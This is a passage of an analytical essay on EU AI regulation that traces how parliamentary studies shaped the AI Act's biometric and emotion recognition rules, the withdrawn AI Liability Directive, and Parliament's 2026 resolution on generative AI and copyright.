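Lenaers lost on the moratorium but supplied much of the text around it. The adopted paragraph limiting facial recognition to "clearly warranted purposes", with its list of data protection conditions, follows his amendment almost word for word. So does the statement that predictive policing cannot be the only basis for an intervention. The evidence linking these passages to Lenaers, whose group opposed the resolution, is much stronger than the evidence linking any passage to González Fuster.

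The wording on other biometric features came instead from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data. In June 2020 the EDPS called for a moratorium on automated recognition in public of faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice and other signals. Parliament used nearly the same list, without faces, and asked for a permanent ban. González Fuster reported the EDPS's call in her study, so members could have found it there, but they could equally have read the original.

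### Wendehorst and Duller on biometric techniques

The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before the resolution passed. The policy department's study on biometrics, *Biometric Recognition and Behavioural Detection*, by Christiane Wendehorst and Yannic Duller of the University of Vienna, followed in August. JURI and the petitions committee had requested it, as Pingen (2021) noted in *Study on Biometric Recognition and Behavioural Detection*. Wendehorst had earlier co-chaired the German government's Data Ethics Commission.

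They defined biometric techniques by the technical processing of data about the body, including its movements and behaviour, as Digital Watch reported in *European Parliament publishes study on biometric profiling*. Within that definition they distinguished several purposes:

- **Authentication** checks whether people are who they claim to be, as when a phone compares its owner's face with one stored template.
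- **Identification** searches for a match among many templates, as when a camera compares a passer-by with a watchlist.
- **Categorisation** assigns someone to a group by lasting characteristics, such as age, sex or ethnic origin.
- **Detection** infers a condition, such as fear, tiredness, illness or an intention to commit a crime.

The distinctions matter because the harm arises at different points. The specific danger of identification begins when someone creates and stores the template, because whoever holds it can recognise that person anywhere, and a person cannot change their face as they would a stolen password. The harm from categorisation depends largely on who chooses the groups and what they assume about the members. Detection can expose things that people have not disclosed or do not know about themselves. Wendehorst and Duller also argued that many objections to biometrics are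 really objections to surveillance or profiling. A company could do either with phone signals or shopping records, which a law limited to biometrics would not cover.

They thought the Commission's proposal went in the right direction but was inconsistent. Its ban on live remote identification in public places had broad exceptions and applied only to law enforcement. A shopping centre could therefore scan its visitors without breaching the ban, though data protection law might still prevent this.

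Their main proposal was to add a new part to the Act for "restricted" applications, between the banned practices and the high-risk ones. It would have covered live remote identification by anyone, public or private, limited the permissible uses of emotion recognition and categorisation, and regulated decisions based on the results. Outright bans would be reserved for practices that nothing could justify. They wanted to add comprehensive surveillance of people's private or working lives and violations of mental privacy to the list of bans, and to let the Commission update that list. They also proposed new definitions, one of which reappeared later.

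### Emotion recognition from proposal to law

The Commission defined an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from "biometric data". It took the meaning of that term from the GDPR, where the data must allow or confirm a person's unique identification. This left a loophole for systems that infer emotions without identifying anyone. For example, the maker of a call-centre program that detects stress in a customer's voice but cannot tell whose voice it is could argue that the program used no biometric data and was therefore not an emotion recognition system.

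Wendehorst and Duller proposed a wider category, "biometrics-based data", which covers signals from the body whether or not they can identify anyone. Parliament's position of 14 June 2023, adopted by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, includes the same category in its definitions, spelled "biometric-based data".

| | Commission, April 2021 | Wendehorst and Duller, August 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
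|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Only data that can identify a person | Also "biometrics-based data" | Also "biometric-based data" | Biometric data, without the identification requirement |
| Police and border use | High-risk | Restricted and high-risk | Banned | High-risk |
| Work and education | Mainly a duty to inform people | Restricted and high-risk | Banned | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
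| Other uses, such as shops | Duty to inform people | Restricted and high-risk | High-risk | High-risk, with a duty to inform people |

Parliament's position matches the study's on the wider data category and on treating emotion recognition in general as high-risk. Parliament added the ban on emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and education. It did not adopt the study's separate part for restricted applications.

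Parliament lost the ban for police and border guards in the negotiations with the Council, and the study's new term was dropped. The idea behind the term survived, however, because the final Act also omits the requirement that biometric data must be able to identify someone. The Act therefore covers the call-centre program. This simpler approach appears to come from the Council's own draft of December 2022.

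The Act's preamble justifies the remaining ban on two grounds. The scientific basis of emotion recognition is doubtful, because people express feelings differently across cultures and situations, and power is unequal between employers and workers and between schools and pupils. Both arguments apply at least as strongly to a police interview, so they also count in favour of what the negotiators removed.

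Others besides Wendehorst and Duller asked for stricter rules. On 18 June 2021, two months before their study appeared, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in a joint opinion that emotion recognition should be prohibited, with exceptions for uses such as health and research. Parliament adopted a text closer to this opinion than to the study. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, also demanded a ban, and other digital rights groups, including Access Now, criticised the narrow definition. According to Computer Weekly, EDRi had thought that the 2021 resolution could influence later debates on the Act. Within Parliament, STOA commissioned another study of the same concepts, which LSTS announced in *New study on biometrics AI by STOA*. González Fuster was one of its two authors.

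The ban had many possible sources. The phrase "biometrics-based data" is better evidence that someone in Parliament used the study, because two drafters are less likely to invent the same unusual term independently. The phrase may still have reached the negotiators through an amendment or a campaign group's paper.

### What became of the police bans, and where the rules stand in late 2026

Other demands from 2021 had mixed success. Parliament's 2023 position banned everyone from using live remote identification in public places, consistent with Wendehorst and Duller's criticism of limiting the ban to police. The final ban again covers only law enforcement and allows exceptions for searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes. Police normally need prior approval from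 a court or an independent authority. The Act classifies searches of recorded footage as high-risk but allows them.

On predictive policing, the Act bans assessing someone's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Software that forecasts crime by district remains legal, as does a tool that supports an officer's judgement when that judgement already rests on facts linked to a crime. Parliament did keep a ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or camera footage, which is aimed at Clearview's method. It also kept the compulsory fundamental rights assessment for public bodies and some private users of high-risk systems.

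The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, authorities have been able to fine violators up to €35 million or, for companies, 7 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. In guidelines published in February 2025, the Commission interpreted the emotion ban as covering inferences from a person's face, voice or way of typing, but not from the content of a written message. Under this interpretation, the ban prohibits an employer from using software to infer anger from a worker's facial expression, but not from the text of the worker's emails.

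The high-risk rules, which cover police use of emotion recognition, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify digital law, and in May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on 2 December 2027 for this class of systems. The deal keeps the biometric bans and adds a ban on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent. Under the 2024 text, AI components of large EU border databases such as ETIAS need not comply until the end of 2030 if they are in service before August 2027. González Fuster had advised the EU in 2020 to write the rules for this field first.

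## Liability after the withdrawn directive, and generative AI and copyright, 2025 and 2026

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive and a revision of the Product Liability Directive on 28 September 2022 as complementary measures. Under the product rules, an individual can claim against a manufacturer for death, injury and certain other losses caused by a defective product. The AI Liability Directive was meant for other claims, brought under national law by any victim, including a company, that somebody's fault led an AI system to cause harm. Discrimination was one of the risks it was supposed to cover, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. The product rules do not help a job applicant whom a recruitment program rejects because of ethnic origin, since the applicant has suffered no injury or property damage.

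### How the directive would have worked

The proposal would have changed how victims prove fault and causation under member states' existing laws, without giving them a new right to compensation.

Suppose the applicant suspects that the employer fed the program unrepresentative data. The AI Act treats recruitment programs as high-risk, so the applicant could have asked a court to order the employer or the program's provider to disclose evidence. The applicant would first have had to try to get the evidence from them directly, and then persuade the court that the claim was plausible. The court would have had to protect trade secrets. If the employer ignored the order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove.

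The directive also contained a presumption of causation. If the applicant proved a breach that was reasonably likely to have influenced the program's score, the court would have presumed that it did. The applicant would still have had to prove that they were rejected because of the low score, and the employer could have rebutted the presumption. For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the judge thought the link between breach and score too difficult to prove without it.

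### How the Commission dropped it

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a second study for JURI with the same title as the first, describes how Members set the proposal aside while they negotiated the AI Act, then asked EPRS for a further impact assessment, which it published on 19 September 2024. EPRS recommended a much more ambitious law. It suggested extending the directive to general-purpose AI and other software, mixing fault-based with strict liability, and perhaps replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability that would apply directly in every member state.

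JURI's members were already divided over whether such rules were needed when they discussed the file on 5 December 2024. They held a hearing on 30 January 2025, which also covered the EPRS study. Twelve days later the Commission put the directive on its list of proposals to withdraw because it foresaw no agreement.

Axel Voss, again JURI's rapporteur, wanted to continue work on the directive, but the internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary in an opinion of 20 May and urged JURI to recommend rejection. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the directive would not have produced uniform rules, and that the Commission should simplify its many digital laws before adding to them. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

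### Bertolini on compliance and the new product rules

Bertolini's study came out on 24 July 2025, after the Commission had announced the withdrawal but before it took effect. He agreed with Virkkunen that the directive would not have created uniform rules, but concluded that the EU needed a stronger law.

He began with what he called a "great reversal". In 2017 Parliament wanted binding rules on liability and left ethics largely to voluntary codes. With the AI Act, the Commission instead set binding duties that companies must meet before harm occurs, and treated liability as less urgent. This matters to victims because a regulator can fine a provider that fails to test a diagnostic program, but the fine does not go to the patient whose tumour the program missed.

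The study's history is broadly right, but the Commission had not given up on liability in 2021. It proposed both directives the following year. In the key findings, Bertolini says the Commission's 2019 experts proposed electronic personhood, when they had rejected it.

The revised Product Liability Directive, which Parliament and the Council adopted in October 2024, covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, if the product breaches mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use. The court can also presume causation when the damage is typical of the defect. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it can presume a defect, causation or both.

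Bertolini thought this was still too little. Under the directive, a defect means a lack of safety, and in his view a program that overlooks a lesion on a scan performs badly but is not unsafe, unlike a scanner that short-circuits and burns the patient. The directive does not cover services or damage to the defective product itself. Disclosure requires separate legal proceedings, and a manufacturer can comply by overwhelming the claimant with documents. The conditions for presuming a defect are so vague that one judge could impose almost absolute liability where another would reject the claim.

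His point about safety and performance is weaker than the others. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the directive requires courts to consider any failure to do so, and a program that looks for tumours might well qualify. He also cites a 2018 evaluation for the Commission, which found that national law was the preferred basis in 20 per cent of the cases where the old directive could have applied. This suggests a weakness in the old directive but hardly proves that it failed.

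### Why Bertolini preferred no directive to the one proposed

Bertolini objected to the AI Liability Directive mainly because it attached its own ideas of fault and causation to national laws that define both differently. In many countries, a court hearing a claim against a doctor asks what that doctor could reasonably have known and done in the circumstances. Under the directive, the court would have asked whether the doctor followed the instructions for the AI program. Victims would have gained only a presumption that the defendant could rebut, so Bertolini expected them to use national rules instead.

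The first of his numbered examples shows the problem with causation. A car has a self-driving function that the driver can switch on and off. It leaves the road in a bend and hits a parked car. The steering may have failed, or the driver may have switched the function off and steered badly, or left it on and ignored a warning to take over. The owner of the parked car does not know which of these happened.

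To benefit from the presumption, the owner would have had to prove that the AI system's output caused the damage. If the court treated the whole car as the AI system, this would have been easy, because the car hit the other one. But the result would have been close to strict liability for every accident that happened while someone was using the technology. If the court asked whether the software or the driver was steering, the owner would first have had to reconstruct the accident, which the presumption was supposed to spare victims from doing. Bertolini thought both readings possible, so courts in different countries could have decided the same accident differently.

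Withdrawal would also leave victims to rely on national law. Bertolini still preferred it because he expected a weak directive to make it harder to pass a better law later. His prediction has some support, since the EU took almost forty years to replace its product liability directive, which he considers a failure.

| Bertolini's ranking | Option | His assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 4: strict liability for high-risk systems, ideally in a regulation | Most certain compensation, least litigation |
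| Second | 3: fault-based liability for high-risk systems, with the burden of proof on the defendant | An acceptable compromise |
| Third | 1: withdraw the directive | National laws drift apart |
| Worst | 2: adopt the directive as proposed | National laws drift apart, and a better EU law becomes less likely |

### The case for a strictly liable operator

Bertolini's preferred option applies his risk management approach to high-risk systems. The liable party could avoid paying only in cases of *force majeure*, an extraordinary event beyond its control, and perhaps if the victim had been reckless. Bertolini wanted no cap on compensation. He considered Parliament's 2020 limit of two million euros for death or injury excessive for a smart-home device and far too low for a driverless car accident with several victims.

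He had become more flexible about scope since 2020. He still preferred to legislate for one class of technology at a time, but accepted the AI Act's high-risk category because a competing classification would cause confusion. He wanted an authority to certify which systems are high-risk, since providers can currently document their own view that a system is not. He opposed separate liability rules for all other AI because that category is so broad that it would include a smart toothbrush.

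The study's abstract calls for a single responsible operator, but in the detailed discussion Bertolini prefers to make two parties strictly liable, each for its own activity. These are the provider, who puts the system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. If the car in the example belongs to a taxi firm, the firm pays as deployer. A private driver is not a deployer under the AI Act, so the provider would presumably pay.

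This does not remove the difficulty entirely. Bertolini would take the rule's wording from Parliament's 2020 text, which covers harm from an activity driven by an AI system. If the driver had switched the function off, the rule would not apply, and the owner of the parked car would again need to know who was steering. Bertolini also identifies the liable party partly by asking whose product or service the victim was using. That works for a hospital patient, but the owner of a parked car was not using anyone's service. His rule would simplify many claims by customers and patients, but fewer by bystanders.

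The burden on innovation is a serious objection. Bertolini relies, as in 2020, on insurance and prices to spread the loss, but concedes that this depends on how readily customers accept higher prices. The right to recover money from suppliers also depends on bargaining power, and a small clinic may have little chance of getting a large software company to agree to reimburse it by contract.

Other opponents want experience with the new product rules first. No court has yet applied them to a product sold under the new regime, and if judges use the presumptions generously, a separate strict rule may add little for people with physical injuries. But waiting would not help the rejected job applicant, whose loss the product rules were never meant to cover. Bertolini replies that member states will not wait. He cites a German law on automated driving and an Italian bill on AI, but the withdrawal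 cannot have caused the German law, which was passed in 2021, before the Commission proposed the directive.

The Commission offered no alternative when it announced the withdrawal. In February 2026, in the explanatory statement to a report on copyright, Voss blamed the loss of the directive on a lack of long-term vision and called the withdrawal "probably legally dubious".

### Lucchi on training and the copyright exception

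JURI had meanwhile taken up generative AI, systems that produce text, images, music or code. The department also published an analysis in October 2025 of how AI could help monitor the application of EU law, but its copyright study contributed more directly to a parliamentary vote. Nicola Lucchi, a professor of comparative law at Pompeu Fabra University (UPF) in Barcelona, presented the copyright study at a workshop in Parliament on 4 June 2025, according to UPF (2025). Parliament published it on 9 July, according to Jones Day's *European Parliament's New Study on Generative AI and Copyright Calls for Overhaul* (2025).

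Developers copy very large numbers of works to train a model, and copying normally requires the rightsholder's permission. The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material. Article 3 allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions to mine works for scientific research. Article 4 allows anyone to mine works for any purpose, provided they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not opted out by reserving the right.

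Lucchi (2025), in *Generative AI and Copyright*, concluded that the exceptions for text and data mining were not designed for generative AI. Searching newspapers for mentions of a disease gives a researcher information about them, whereas training a model on the same newspapers gives a developer a system that can write articles and compete with them. Lucchi thought that applying the exceptions to such training distorted their purpose.

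Lawyers who read the exception more widely have a good textual argument. The directive defines mining as any automated technique for analysing text and data to generate information, including patterns and correlations, and training a model is largely a search for patterns. The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs under Article 4 of the directive, which would make little sense if that article never covered training. Lucchi's narrower reading is more persuasive about what legislators had in mind in 2019 than about the text they adopted.

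The wide reading does not make all training lawful. Under EU and international law, an exception must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rightsholder, and a model that replaces the works it was trained on may do both. In 2025 a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the rules in a dispute between a press publisher and Google over Google's chatbot.

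### Opt-outs, payment and AI output

Lucchi's criticism of the opt-out is mainly practical. A photographer can put a machine-readable reservation on their own website, but a copy of the same picture on a news site or fan page may carry none. No tagging method reliably tracks these copies, and there is no common standard for the reservation. Lucchi therefore proposed exploring a change to prior authorisation, with a single register of permissions that the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) might oversee.

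AI developers object that they cannot find and negotiate with the owner of every text on the internet, and that a rule requiring permission would favour the companies rich enough to buy licences. Lucchi notes that large developers already make licensing deals with publishers and image banks. Those deals show that licensing large catalogues is feasible, but they are little evidence that developers could license work from millions of individual authors. To protect smaller developers, Lucchi suggests lighter duties for non-profit and open-source projects below certain thresholds of computing power or revenue.

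Lucchi also wanted a statutory payment scheme, either a collective licence or a levy on AI output, with collecting societies distributing the money. This is hard to reconcile with prior authorisation, which makes developers negotiate with authors, because authors would lose the power to refuse if the law let developers train in return for a levy. Lucchi proposes restoring authors' control first and adding statutory payment later, but the two aims could still conflict once the payment scheme begins.

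On AI output, the study keeps to the existing principle that copyright protects human creation. Lucchi argued that material produced entirely by a machine should remain in the public domain and advised against creating a new right for it. Lucchi also recommended that EU law set common criteria for works that people make with AI's help, which member states currently treat differently.

To make this enforceable, developers would keep standardised logs of their training data, and the EU's AI Office would audit random samples. Lucchi also sketched three futures for the creative sector in 2030. As the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Parliament publishes study on generative AI and copyright* summarises them, full reform leads to legal certainty and payment, partial reform leads to continued litigation, and inaction leads to the collapse of sustainable creative industries. These scenarios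 illustrate Lucchi's argument and are not forecasts.

### What Parliament adopted in March 2026

Voss was also rapporteur for the copyright file. Parliament adopted the resolution on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. It cites Lucchi's study among its sources, whereas Parliament's resolutions on robots and police AI did not cite the department's studies. The table compares the study with a summary of the adopted text, the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. For AI output, it also includes JURI's version from the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026).

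| | Lucchi, July 2025 | Parliament, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mining exception | Not designed for generative AI | Its application is ambiguous and needs swift clarification |
| Consent to training | Explore a move to prior authorisation | Keep the opt-out and make it work |
| Register | Permissions, perhaps under EUIPO | Refusals, under EUIPO |
| Payment | Statutory scheme | Voluntary collective licences for each sector |
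| AI output | No copyright for purely machine-made works, common criteria for AI-assisted ones | No copyright for purely machine-made works |

Parliament agreed more with Lucchi's diagnosis than with the proposed remedies. Its register would list the works that developers may not use, so the work of authors who do nothing would still be included in the training data. Members also opposed letting developers buy a global licence for a flat fee, which is similar to a collective scheme Lucchi had considered. They wanted rightsholders to negotiate the price. Rightsholders could then still refuse, but an individual illustrator might earn more from a levy than from negotiating with a large AI company. Parliament also asked the Commission to examine whether developers could pay immediately for past training.

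Members wanted stronger protection for the press. They wanted publishers and journalists to control uses of their work beyond training, for example when a chatbot retrieves a current article to answer a question. They also wanted AI companies to compensate news outlets whose traffic and revenue they divert.

Parliament also proposed a rebuttable presumption, as the withdrawn liability directive had. If a provider does not meet the transparency duties Parliament proposed, courts should presume that it used the protected works unless it proves otherwise. This would help authors considerably, because they cannot inspect training data. But the presumption would establish only that the provider used a work, and a court would still have to decide whether the mining exception allowed that use.

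JURI's text would apply EU copyright law to every model on the European market, wherever the developer trained it, and bar those that do not comply. The committee argued that European companies would otherwise compete with rivals that trained under looser rules. Developers can object that a country's copyright law normally applies only within its territory, and that they would be liable in Europe for copying that was lawful where they did it.

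JURI asked for an urgent assessment before the Commission's planned review of copyright rules, but "without presupposing the need for legislative revision". The resolution does not oblige the Commission to propose a law, and the Commission could carry out the assessment and still conclude that the 2019 directive should stay as it is.
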